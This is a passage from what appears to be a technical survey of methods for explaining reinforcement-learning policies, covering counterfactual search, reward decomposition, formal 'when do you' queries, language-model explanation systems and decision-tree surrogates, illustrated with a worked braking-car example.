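This is Proven until the box is large enough to contain an input with the target output, and Falsified from then on. (The published formula lacks the "not", so as printed it is false for every box.) The relaxation theorem justifies binary search over a half-width.

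For the car, if both half-widths are ε, the smallest v − g in the box is 3 − 2ε. The breakpoint is therefore ε = 1, and the corner of that box is g = 4, v = 5. A half-width of 2 for the gap and 0 for the speed is also a breakpoint, but its corner is 2 from the centre. Reinfier tries different combinations of half-widths and reports the smallest distance from the centre of a box to its corner.

The counterfactual can be anywhere in the box, so the distance to the corner is an upper bound on the distance to the counterfactual. Suppose a different policy brakes whenever v is at least 5. From v = 6, a box with equal half-widths again gives a bound of 1.41, although lowering the speed by just over 1 is enough to stop the policy from braking. A search over all combinations of half-widths would find the true distance, because one of the boxes has its corner at the nearest counterfactual, but a search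 in steps may miss that box.

### Four distances for Aurora

Yang and colleagues report four results for Aurora. The changes are in latency inflation, latency ratio and send ratio, in that order.

| Starting point | Result sought | Changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy loss: inflation at least 0, latency ratio at least 1, send ratio at least 2 | Aurora always lowers its rate | 0.60, 0.40, 0.87 | 1.130 |
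| Excellent conditions | Output close to 0, so the rate stays the same | 0.00, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.199 |
| Inflation 2, latency ratio 2, send ratio 10 (output −1.119) | Output above 0 | 2.20, 1.20, 0.16 | 2.511 |
| Inflation −0.7, latency ratio 0.5, send ratio 1 (output 7.275) | Output below 0 | 0.40, 0.90, 0.92 | 1.348 |

UINT, the earlier tool, can answer only the last two questions. Its results match Reinfier's except for one entry, 0.9 instead of 0.92. This suggests that both searches work, but none of the four numbers is the distance from a real network state to its nearest counterfactual:

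- The 1.130 comes from shrinking a region. The search raised the lower limits on the three statistics until the property held, so the number measures how far an engineer would have to weaken the property.
- The box behind the 2.511 has its centre at inflation 0 and both ratios 1, not at the listed starting point. Send ratios in this box go no higher than 1.16, far from the listed value of 10.
- The boxes behind the 0.199, the 2.511 and the 1.348 all include latency ratios and send ratios below 1, so the verifier may have found an impossible input. Requiring both ratios to be at least 1 would rule this out.

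The distances also include only one value of each statistic, although Aurora receives ten. If all ten values changed by the full amount, the distance across the 30 inputs would be about three times as large.

### The region where the action stays the same

The nearest counterfactual shows one way to change a decision, but not how many other changes would leave it unchanged. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes both for policies with discrete states. It defines the distance between two states as the total change in the numerical inputs, plus one for each categorical input that differs, such as a taxi's destination. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1.

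The search starts at the actual state and spreads from neighbour to neighbour:

1. Ask the policy for its action in the next state on the list.
2. If the action is the same as in the actual state, add the state to the "robustness region" and put its neighbours on the list.
3. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
4. Continue until the list is empty, then keep the counterfactuals closest to the actual state.

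Suppose the braking car's gap and speed take only whole values, which gives 99 states. From g = 3, v = 6, the search finds a region of 54 states in which the car brakes. The nearest counterfactuals are three units away, at (3, 3), (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6). The search needs 63 queries, one for each state in the region and one for each of the 9 states that border it.

The method gives an exact result without access to the network's weights, but it requires a deterministic policy and a region small enough to search. For larger regions, a shorter search stops once it has checked every state at the distance where the first different action appears. It still finds all the nearest counterfactuals, but not the whole region.

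Elashkin and Grumberg treat a small region as a possible sign of brittleness. In MiniGrid, an agent walked through an empty room towards a goal. The region for one state where it moved forward contained 16 states, but the region for another contained only 2, so almost any change in position or direction would have made the agent turn.

A small region can also mean that the action requires precision. In a taxi game, a fully trained policy's decision to pick up a passenger had a region of 3 states, which differed only in the destination. A region this small is correct, because a pickup works only where the passenger is. In the same state, an untrained policy drove into a wall, and the region for that decision had 9 states. In another state, the region grew from 1 state halfway through training, when the policy wrongly chose north, to 125 at the end, when it chose south. A region's size is therefore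 hard to interpret without knowing the right action in the neighbouring states.

### When is a counterfactual reachable?

All the methods so far measure how similar two states are, but similar states can be many actions apart. The braking car at g = 3, v = 6 cannot reach its nearest counterfactual, just beyond g = 4, v = 5, because the gap never grows while the car ahead stands still. But one step of braking takes it to g = 2.25, v = 3, where v − g is 0.75 and the policy no longer brakes. By Euclidean distance, this state is more than twice as far away as the nearest counterfactual.

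Someone who wants to know how to get a different action from the policy needs a reachable state. An engineer looking for faults may also want unreachable states, since a different starting point or a faulty sensor could produce them. STACHE's regions can include unreachable states, and 96 of the taxi game's 500 states never occur.

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for reachable counterfactuals by trying sequences of actions in a simulator. It ranks sequences higher if they are short, if the policy would be likely to choose them, and if they reliably lead to a state where the policy takes the requested action. Reliability matters in environments where chance events may change the situation before the sequence is complete. The method estimates it by running each sequence ten times.

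One experiment compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid game where an agent tries to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to turn a given state into a similar one where the policy acts differently. Only 76% of the states it generated were possible under the rules, and only 58% led to the requested action. RACCER scored 100% on both by design, because it visits only states that the simulator produces and discards those where the policy takes the wrong action. But it found a counterfactual for only 75% of requests. In 80 of its 123 failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

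Gajcin and Dusparic also showed the explanations to 121 people. Those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. The RACCER group was no better at choosing which of two agents suited a stated goal.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) repeated the comparison on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. The generated states were plausible in 82% of cases, and the rest broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The states found by searching were all plausible, but each search took between 35 and 191 seconds on average. The generator took less than a millisecond, after more than half a day of training. RACCER-Rewind, one of the search methods, goes back several steps and looks for earlier actions that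 would have led to a different decision now.

### Changing the actions

An engineer can find out what would have followed a different action by making the change in a simulator and letting the run continue. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that takes requests in natural language, lets users hold a different action for a chosen period or substitute another policy. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses such changes to check whether a run was good. In Acrobot, where a policy swings up a two-jointed arm, every deviation tried from one selected run took longer to reach the goal. This supports the claim that the run was efficient, but untried deviations could still be faster.

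Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to a whole sequence of actions that would have given a higher total reward. They measure the change as

D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where aᵢ is the original action at step i, a′ᵢ is the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each term is roughly the percentage by which an action changes.

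Searching all sequences directly is impractical, so Dong and colleagues train a second policy to maximize the total reward minus λD, where λ sets how heavily changes to the actions are penalized. This policy can produce alternatives for many recorded runs. It can also follow fixed rules, such as a doctor's instructions, in certain states. Training doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest possible changes.

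The main example is a simulated diabetes patient who receives insulin every three minutes. Over one recorded hour, the total reward for keeping blood glucose in a healthy range was 12.8. The best of three alternatives raised it to 13.7 with D = 1.13, an average change of about 6% per dose. This alternative also followed a rule to give 0.03 units of insulin whenever glucose was below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

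In Lunar Lander, where a policy lands a small spacecraft, the method found a better sequence for 81% of test runs. Adding a rule that the engines stay off at low sideways speeds reduced this to 31%. For comparison, Dong and colleagues reran the original policy, which beat the recorded run in 61% of cases. When they compared the gain in reward with the size of the change, the new method beat the rerun policy in only 38% of the cases where the comparison was possible. That figure rose to 94% when they trained and tested with three strengths of gravity. Each test set contained only 12 runs.

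COUNTERPOL changes the policy instead of a single run. *BXRL* (2026) describes it as a search for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its performance to a chosen level. Comparing the old and new policies shows which states matter most for performance. However, several changes may be equally small, and the method may find a different one each time.

### The same run with the same luck

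Rerunning a policy can give a better result by chance, so a counterfactual about a particular run should keep the chance events of that run fixed and change only the action. This is easy in a simulator that can replay the same random events. With recorded real-world data, it may be impossible to know how those events would have affected the outcome under another action.

Suppose two ways of braking each prevent a crash in half of all emergencies, and a car that used the first one crashed. If both methods work on dry roads and fail on ice, the second would have failed too. If each works exactly where the other fails, the second would have prevented the crash. Both cases fit the same success rates, so based on those rates alone, the probability that the second method would have prevented the crash could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

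In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) therefore compute a range for the probability of each counterfactual outcome. The range also allows for errors in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. They add two assumptions to keep the range narrow enough to be useful. One is that the outcome changes only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one. In the braking example, the two methods have equal success rates, so under this assumption the second would also have failed. The method's guarantee depends on such assumptions being true.

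With these ranges, Lally and colleagues look for the fewest changes to a recorded run that guarantee a chosen expected reward in the worst case. In one grid game, the agent had walked into a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them reached the goal. With two changes, more than 60% reached it. A common alternative, which assumes a particular causal model, often underestimated how many changes were necessary. The method works on systems with finitely many states, so it doesn't apply directly to policies with continuous inputs, such as Aurora.

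### Splitting the expected return into parts

A policy's designer may care less about one alternative run than about what an action leads to on average. The usual measure is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. But a single number doesn't show what the policy gains or gives up. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, split it into the parts of the reward:

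Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the parts. For Aurora these are throughput, latency and loss. For video streaming they are picture quality, changes in quality, and stalling, when the video stops to load.

Patel and colleagues describe two similar states in which a streaming policy chose medium quality in the first and high quality in the second. LIME, which scores the importance of inputs, highlighted much the same inputs in both states and for both choices. CrystalBox showed that high quality would probably have caused stalling in the first state but not in the second.

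To estimate the parts, CrystalBox replays recorded network conditions in a simulator and adds up each part of the reward separately. Some runs begin with an action the policy would not have chosen, so the data also covers alternatives. A neural network then learns to predict the totals from the state and the action. On new recordings, its predictions for both streaming and Aurora were more accurate than averages over sampled runs. The predictions took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 milliseconds for sampling.

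CrystalBox can also help adjust a reward. Patel and colleagues examined states where a policy lowered the video quality although conditions seemed good, and found that the expected stalling penalty was usually the main reason. When they reduced the weight of that penalty, these drops became less frequent. CrystalBox's explanations describe the expected results of an action, which may differ from what the network computes when it chooses, since a policy such as the braking policy contains no forecast.

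*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected return by time instead. For each future step, the method predicts the probability of events such as picking up a passenger or running out of fuel. In a taxi game with limited fuel and random traffic delays, a taxi with 10 units of fuel would probably pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and reach the passenger only after about 18 steps. The policy's behaviour therefore has a threshold between 9 and 10 units of fuel, which a single expected return would not show.

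The same predictions can compare a chosen action with a rejected one. In another state, the policy drove south, which usually led to a quick pickup but carried about a 50% risk of running out of fuel at step 6. Driving east would have meant refuelling first, with a longer trip and a similar overall risk. Ruggeri and colleagues checked their predictions against exact calculations and found a mean squared error below 0.001 for every event, but the largest single errors in probability reached 0.28 for chosen actions and 0.78 for rejected ones.

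## When does the policy do this, and what does it do then?

The taxi refuels first when it has 9 units of fuel but not when it has 10. This shows where one decision changes, for one passenger at one place on the map. Someone who works alongside a policy usually wants a broader answer, such as a description of all the situations in which the taxi refuels first. A method that answers this kind of question has to find those situations and describe them briefly enough for a person to use.

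### Answers from recorded behaviour

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early system of this kind for robots that work with people. The system matches each question to one of a few templates, such as "When do you do X?", "Why didn't you do X?" and "What do you do when Y?". It builds its answers from a list of predicates, the yes-or-no statements about states that predicate abstraction also uses to group states.

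To answer a question about when a robot takes a certain action, Hayes and Shah's system collects the recorded states in which the robot took that action and notes which predicates were true in each. It then looks for a short combination of predicates that is true in these states but not in the others, and puts the result into a sentence. Hayes and Shah applied this method to both hand-written controllers and policies from reinforcement learning.

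Suppose the braking policy has two predicates, "close" (the gap g is at most 2) and "fast" (the speed v is at least 5), and the record contains five states:

| Gap | Speed | Close? | Fast? | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 3 | No | No | No |

The shortest description that fits the record is "I brake when I am close and fast". It is wrong for a state such as g = 3 and v = 9, where the car brakes at the maximum level although it isn't close, but the record contained no such state.

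A longer record would reveal the error, but these two predicates can't express the correct answer. The policy always brakes when the car is close and fast, but each of the other three combinations contains some states where it brakes and some where it doesn't. A third predicate, "the speed exceeds the gap by at least 1", would give an exact answer, but someone would already have to know most of the answer to think of it.

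*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) objects that on larger tasks the lists of predicates grow until the explanation no longer makes sense, and that the lists never explain why the agent acted as it did. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shortens the answers to "what" questions about teams of agents. The basic method lists every action the agents might take in the matching states, while the improved method keeps only actions relevant to the predicates in the question and reports the most frequent.

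### How Fanoos finds and describes situations

Descriptions learned from samples of behaviour come without a guarantee that they are true of the policy. Bayani and Mitsch (2020), in *Fanoos*, therefore analyse the network itself. Their tool, whose name means "lantern" in Farsi, accepts three types of question:

| Question | What the answer describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When do you …? | Inputs that could lead to the behaviour | When do you move at high speed? |
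| What do you do when …? | Outputs that could occur in these states | What do you do when you are close to the target position? |
| What are the circumstances in which …? | Inputs and outputs together | What are the circumstances in which you are close to the target position and steer right? |

Users can join predicates with "and" and "or". The answer to a "when" question is built as follows:

1. Fanoos divides the permitted inputs into boxes, with one range for each input. It passes each box through the network to get a range for each output that is certain to contain every real value.
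2. If these output ranges rule out the behaviour, it drops the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box into two or three along its longest side and tries again, until it reaches a limit on the number of cuts or the size of the boxes.
3. For each remaining box, it looks for predicates that are true throughout the box. It prefers specific ones, which it identifies by sampling points further and further outside the box and noting which predicates fail first.
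4. It selects a small set of predicates that together describe all the boxes. Where no predicate fits, it prints the numerical ranges of the box instead.

A user who finds the answer too detailed can ask for a more abstract one, and Fanoos then typically repeats the analysis with larger boxes or merges neighbouring ones. If the user asks for less abstraction, Fanoos uses smaller boxes. Users can also return to an earlier answer or exclude a predicate they find unhelpful.

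Each question type has a "usually" version that uses sampling instead of formal analysis. Sampling leaves out situations that are possible but have probability zero. For example, the braking policy outputs a level of exactly 1 only on the line v − g = 1. A formal analysis has to include this line, but a randomly drawn state will almost never lie on it.

The word "usually" can mislead, because Bayani and Mitsch answer "usually" questions with the regions where sampling found the behaviour at least once. The answer to "When do you usually brake?" could therefore include a region where the policy brakes only occasionally.

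### Why a sound answer can include too much

A formal answer from Fanoos covers every situation that produces the behaviour, but it may also include some that never do. This can happen with the braking policy, b = ReLU(v − g) − ReLU(v − g − 4), when the question is "When do you not brake?", meaning when b is below 1.

In the box with gaps from 0 to 2 and speeds from 7.5 to 10, the first unit's output lies between 5.5 and 10, and the second's between 1.5 and 6. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a brake level between −0.5 and 8.5, so the box has to stay in the answer. The brake level is actually 4 everywhere in the box. As with the false alarm in reachability analysis, the computed range is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the two outputs rising and falling together.

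Smaller boxes reduce the error. If we cut the state space into 16 equal boxes, we can't drop any of them, although the policy brakes everywhere in five. With 64 boxes, we can drop 25, and each of the remaining 39 contains a state where the policy doesn't brake. These 39 boxes still cover 61% of the state space, while the policy doesn't brake in only 50% of it, because a box stays in the answer even if the policy brakes everywhere in it except one corner.

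The description can add further states, because a predicate that is true throughout a box may also be true far outside it, and the user sees the predicate rather than the box. Similarly, the answer to a "What do you do when" question may list actions that the policy never takes in the states asked about.

### The double-pendulum experiments

Bayani and Mitsch tested Fanoos on a policy that balances two poles, joined end to end, on a moving cart. The policy has seven inputs, including the poles' angles and the cart's position. It outputs a torque between −1 and 1 newton metres and an estimate of future reward. The vocabulary contained 62 predicates about inputs, 12 about outputs and 4 about both.

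In one exchange, the first line of the answer was that the cart's position is "near normal levels". The answer included two scores for this line, which covered 61% of the volume of the boxes and was the only line to cover 46%. When the user asked for a less abstract answer, the first line became a combination of five conditions, including a high angle for the second pole and a low cart speed, and covered only 12% of the volume. These scores count all states in the boxes equally, so a line with a high score may still describe states that the policy rarely encounters.

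The main evaluation used more than 130 simulated conversations, divided between the pendulum and a model of computer usage. A program asked random questions and then requested more and less abstract answers. The table shows the median change after each request in the pendulum conversations.

| Measure | After "less abstract" | After "more abstract" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of boxes | +2 | −16 |
| Total volume of the boxes, as a share of the input space | −0.168 | +0.166 |
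| Number of alternatives in the answer | +2 | −2.5 |
| Number of different named predicates | +1 | −4.5 |
| Number of bare numerical ranges | +1.5 | −1.5 |

All of these changes go in the requested direction. The second row also suggests how much a coarse answer can overstate where the behaviour occurs. Both versions of a formal answer cover every situation with the behaviour, so the behaviour never occurs in the 17% of the input space that the more detailed version typically leaves out.

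Of all the predicates in two successive answers, typically only about 6% appeared in both, so a user who asks for a little more detail may get a description that looks unrelated to the previous one. No human users took part, so it is unknown whether people find this confusing.

Bayani and Mitsch also made the input space in these tests wider than the range of states the policy usually visited, so that users could ask about rare situations. For example, training runs ended whenever the poles fell below a certain height, but an engineer may want to know whether the policy would at least try to recover.

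### Conditions that guarantee an action

If a "when" answer is sound, the policy never shows the behavior in question in the states the answer leaves out. The braking policy therefore definitely brakes in the 25 boxes left out of the answer to "When do you not brake?" These boxes cover 39% of the state space, while the policy actually brakes in 50% of it. The same calculation thus gives both a region that contains every state where the policy doesn't brake (an overapproximation) and a region that contains only states where it does (an underapproximation).

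Dathathri, Gao and Murray's *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* computes such regions by working backwards from the action, one layer at a time. The method was used to answer questions like "What makes the cart go left?" for a cart-pole controller with two hidden layers. Each region took less than five minutes to compute, and two linear inequalities were enough to describe a set of states in which the controller is certain to choose a given direction. A controller built from these simple descriptions also achieved a perfect score. Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but exponentially with the number of units in each layer.

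Another way to find guaranteed conditions is to use the on-off patterns of a network's units. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start from one input and remove as much of its pattern as they can without losing the guarantee. For the braking policy at g = 1 and v = 9, the method works like this:

1. Record the pattern. Both units are on.
2. Ask a verifier whether every state with this pattern leads to braking. It does.
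3. Remove the conditions on a whole layer, starting with the last. This policy has only one hidden layer, and without any conditions the guarantee fails, so put them back.
4. Remove the conditions in this layer one at a time. The first unit's condition can go, because the second unit being on is enough to guarantee braking. The second unit's condition has to stay.

The second unit is on when v − g is above 4, so the resulting property is "whenever the speed exceeds the gap by more than 4, the policy brakes". Unlike an ordinary verifier query, this method didn't require anyone to write the property down beforehand.

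The property is true but incomplete. If the method starts from g = 3 and v = 5 instead, only the first unit is on, and this pattern alone doesn't guarantee braking because v − g could be 0.5. The method then adds the required output as a condition and returns "v − g is between 1 and 4". Together, the two properties cover every state in which the policy brakes. A larger network can have far too many patterns to collect.

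Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They analysed one of its 45 networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. The inputs describe the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and the output is either "clear of conflict" or a recommendation to make a weak or strong turn left or right.

To find conditions that apply to many inputs, they first looked for patterns in a single hidden layer. A decision tree trained on 384,221 sample inputs suggested which units' on-off states go with each recommendation. One pattern in the fifth layer matched 109,417 of the inputs, all with the recommendation "clear of conflict". In five minutes, the verifier proved a stricter version with conditions on 48 of the layer's 50 units.

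This pattern describes activity inside the network, so an engineer can't yet tell from it which situations are involved. Gopinath and colleagues therefore added the patterns of the earlier layers, which turns each condition into a set of linear inequalities on the inputs. They proved 3,600 of these properties, taking an average of one minute each. The properties came from 5,532 sample inputs, so each accounts for only about one and a half inputs on average.

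To make the properties readable, the researchers fitted a box inside each one. In one of these boxes, the other aircraft is between 13,670 and 25,541 feet away, 107 to 125 degrees off the drone's nose, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both speeds inside given ranges. The network always reports "clear of conflict" there, which makes sense because the two aircraft are moving apart. But in 18 of the 20 boxes the paper lists, at least one input is fixed at a single value, such as a speed of exactly 0 for the other aircraft, so a real measurement would hardly ever fall inside them.

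Experts on the system confirmed that some of the conditions were valid and new to them. The patterns also helped with ordinary verification. The verifier had been unable to resolve one property of the network within a 12-hour limit. Gopinath and colleagues used the fifth-layer pattern to split the property into smaller questions and checked them in parallel. The slowest took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

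### Questions in ordinary language

All these methods require the user to know what to ask and how to phrase it. *Why?* (2021) presents PolicyExplainer, which offers a panel with three types of question, including "When would you take this action?", and answers with rules from a decision tree. More recent systems use language models to let people ask in their own words.

*TalkToAgent* divides the work among five language-model agents, which by default all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

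- The coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool and its settings.
- The coder writes a program if the tool needs one, for example a simple alternative policy to compare with the original.
- The evaluator checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the request.
- The debugger examines errors and tells the coder how to fix them.
- The explainer describes the resulting charts in words.

The tools are conventional. One estimates Shapley values for the inputs, another splits the expected reward into parts, and three others simulate alternative actions, styles of behaviour or policies.

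Requests about style show how much interpretation this can involve. If a user asks what would happen under "more conservative" control, the coordinator translates the phrase into a number α and changes the recorded actions by the formula

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the original action at time t and a′ₜ is the new one. With α = 0.3, if the original policy raises a pump's voltage from 2 to 6, the new voltage rises only to 3.2 in the first step. Values above 1 exaggerate changes and stand for "aggressive" behaviour. A different reading of "conservative", such as keeping the tanks further from overflowing, would lead to a different comparison.

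The test policy controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. The researchers wrote 90 questions and checked how often the coordinator chose the right type of tool. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 96.7%. Its detailed results, averaged over ten repetitions, are 97.5% when the prompt included a few examples and 96.6% when it did not. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors concerned requests that fit more than one tool, such as "keep the same action".

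These rates measure only how often a question reached the right tool. Every test question was one of the five types the system supports, so the test doesn't show whether the coordinator would recognize a question that none of its tools can answer. "When do you do this?" is such a question, because *TalkToAgent* leaves explanations of the whole policy to future work.

In a separate test, the coder received the same ten requests for alternative policies in each of seven trials. A request counted as a failure if the system had no valid program after ten attempts. The debugger reduced the number of both attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same kind of error. A program was valid if it ran and the evaluator accepted it. The evaluator is another language model, so this result depends partly on its judgement.

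The researchers assessed the final explanations only by reading them, and two of their examples show why a stricter test would be useful. In the first, they corrected an error in the code for the Shapley values, and the results changed slightly. Reading an explanation may not reveal such an error, because a language model can describe wrong numbers as fluently as correct ones.

In the second, a user asked whether the opposite control would prevent the water in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. The researchers report that it did so immediately but worsened the same problem in tank 2. The explainer's printed answer is that the opposite control "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilizes both tanks. It omits the improvement in tank 1, which the user had asked about.

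### Rules that a language model reads aloud

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) covers the whole policy. Its system fits if-then rules to the controller's behaviour at the scale the user asks about: a single state, its neighbourhood, a larger region or the entire state space. One language model, the planner, works out the scale from the question, and another, the interpreter, turns the rules into a report.

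The rules are fuzzy, which means that a state can belong partly to one category and partly to another. A pole that turns slowly to the left, for example, might count as 30% "negative" and 70% "neutral". The fitted model's output is a weighted average over all the rules:

û(x) = Σ ωₙ(x) fₙ(x)

Here ωₙ(x) is the degree to which rule n applies in state x, and fₙ(x) is a linear formula for the action. To keep the rules readable, the system shows a single average number in place of each formula.

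Nine rules described the whole state space for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. In one rule, the force is about −21,317 when both the pole's angle and its angular velocity are negative. In another, it is about −16,016 when the angular velocity is negative but the angle is positive. The direction of the force therefore depends mainly on which way the pole is turning. An engineer can use these rules to answer "What do you do when the pole is turning to the negative side?", but each number is a typical value for its category and doesn't bound what the controller might do.

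GPT-5.2's summary of these rules was that the controller opposes the pole's current motion. The rules only show that the force has the same sign as the motion. Whether this opposes the motion depends on how a push on the cart affects the pole, so the summary must also have drawn on some knowledge of pendulums. The summary is plausible here, but for a less familiar machine a reader would have trouble telling which statements come from the rules and which from the language model.

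The pendulum also shows that rules can match a controller's actions without reproducing its runs. Yin and colleagues let the fitted rules control the pendulum and compared the results with those of the original controller. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) for 50 starting states.

| Rules | Error in the force | Error in the angle over a run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole state space | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
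| Fitted to the neighbourhood of the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Fitted to the neighbourhood, then adjusted with data from the whole space | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Adjusted again to match the controller's run | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

Fitting the rules to the neighbourhood reduced the force error by a factor of 20, but the runs were no closer to the original because the pendulum soon left the neighbourhood. The last adjustment requires both a model of the machine and access to the controller.

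In a test with 1,000 generated questions, language models with at most 4 billion parameters always recognized questions about a single state or the whole controller, but some models sometimes mistook a question about a region for several questions about single states. If the planner can't determine the scale, it explains the whole state space. As with Fanoos and *TalkToAgent*, this evaluation does not show whether people understood the answers, since the users in the case studies were simulated.

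A harder test used a wheeled robot that steers around three obstacles. Yin and colleagues replaced the controller's 14 inputs with five that are easier to interpret, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. On four maps, the local rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for the linear models that LIME fits. The rules describe only the size of the difference in speed between the two wheels, so an engineer can learn from them when the robot turns sharply but not whether it turns left or right.

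## Can a simpler model stand in for the network?

The fuzzy rules that Yin and colleagues fitted to a pendulum controller are a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy. Some engineers study a surrogate to learn about the network, while others run it in the network's place. A replacement only has to perform the task well, but a surrogate meant to explain the network must reproduce the network's actions, including its mistakes.

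### Fitting a tree to a policy

The most common surrogate is a decision tree. It sorts states by a series of tests, such as "is the speed at least 5?", and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that gives an action. The simplest way to fit a tree is to run the policy, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and pass this data to a standard algorithm such as CART, which repeatedly picks the test that best separates states with different actions.

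Suppose the braking car starts at v = 10 and g = 8, with the equations of motion given earlier. The policy brakes in the first four of the run's first ten states. A tree that uses only the earlier speed test, "brake when v is at least 5", matches the policy in nine of those ten states.

When the tree controls the car, with a brake level of 2 whenever it brakes, the car is at v = 4 and g = 3.5 after three steps. The tree leaves the brakes off from then on, and the car crashes four steps later. The record contained no state with a speed of 4 and a very small gap, because the policy never reached one.

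An algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) corrects the tree on the states that the tree itself reaches:

1. Let the current tree control the system and record the states.
2. Ask the original policy what it would have done in each of them.
3. Add these states and actions to the data, and train a new tree on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat.

In the example, the policy would have braked at v = 4 with gaps of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, but not with a gap of 3.5. No tree can match all four answers by testing speed alone, so the new data makes the next tree more likely to test the gap.

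VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds a weight for each state. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight as

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return if the policy acts as usual, and the minimum is the expected return after the worst possible action. The weight is small on an open road, where one unnecessary touch of the brakes costs little, and large just behind another car. VIPER draws its training states in proportion to these weights, fits a tree in each round and keeps the best one. Its trees are much smaller than DAgger's, although *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that they are still not the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

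Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a solver could check. For a toy version of the game Pong, they turned a network of 600 neurons into a tree with 31 nodes. They then used a solver to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle, with an invariant to cover games of any length. In under five seconds, the solver found an error that occurs when the ball starts on the right. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the error. They also proved that a tree for cart-pole was stable, and they report that their trees performed as well as the original networks.

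These proofs apply to the trees, which is enough if the tree is the policy that will run. A tree that a solver can check easily may still be hard for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for people to work through the computation themselves, even though a program can always list the tests that led to an action.

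### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's actions match the policy's. For discrete actions, it is usually the share of states in which the two choose the same action. For continuous actions, researchers usually report the mean squared error. Both measures are averages over states, so they depend on which states are included.

The one-test tree for the braking car has at least three different fidelities:

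| States compared | Agreement on whether to brake |
|---|---|
| First ten states of the policy's run | 90% |
| The whole state space, evenly weighted | 80% |
| The seven states before the tree's own crash | 57% |

Disagreement in rare states hardly affects average fidelity. If a policy brakes in only 1% of recorded states, a tree that never brakes but matches the policy everywhere else has a fidelity of 99%. VIPER's weights reduce this problem during training, but they depend on good estimates of future reward and can't correct the tree in situations that never came up.

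### A tree that also predicts what happens next

A tree fitted only to actions says nothing about how well the agent is doing or where it is going. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, therefore grow a single tree whose leaves predict the action, the expected future reward (the value) and the change in state over the next time step. They score each candidate test by

Q* = θ_A Q_A / I_A + θ_V Q_V / I_V + θ_D Q_D / I_D

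Q_A is how much the test reduces the variation in actions within each group, and I_A is the variation in actions across the whole dataset. The other terms are defined the same way for value (V) and change in state (D). The user sets the weights θ. The tree also stores how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf.

Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a simulated road with two state variables, position and speed. With equal weights, a large tree predicted actions and changes in state almost as well as trees grown for only one of those purposes. It was clearly worse than a specialized tree at predicting value.

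The same tree can answer several questions from earlier sections. The boundaries of a leaf explain an action. For example, the car accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. A nearby leaf with a different action provides a counterfactual. If the car's speed were at least 0.045, it would accelerate to the left. To find a typical route between two situations, a program searches for the most probable sequence of leaves and draws a path through them.

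Bewley and Lawry ran a larger test on Lunar Lander, which has eight state variables, using the highest-scoring agent in a public collection. They fitted a tree with 450 leaves to 100,000 observations. The tree predicted higher value for approaches from the left, even though the task is symmetric. In simulation, landers approaching from the right took a wider curve and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground. The lander also tended to overshoot when it recovered from a tilt to one side but not the other.

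An average score would not have shown this asymmetry. But the simulated routes come from the tree, so an engineer should confirm such a finding by running the agent itself from mirrored starting positions.

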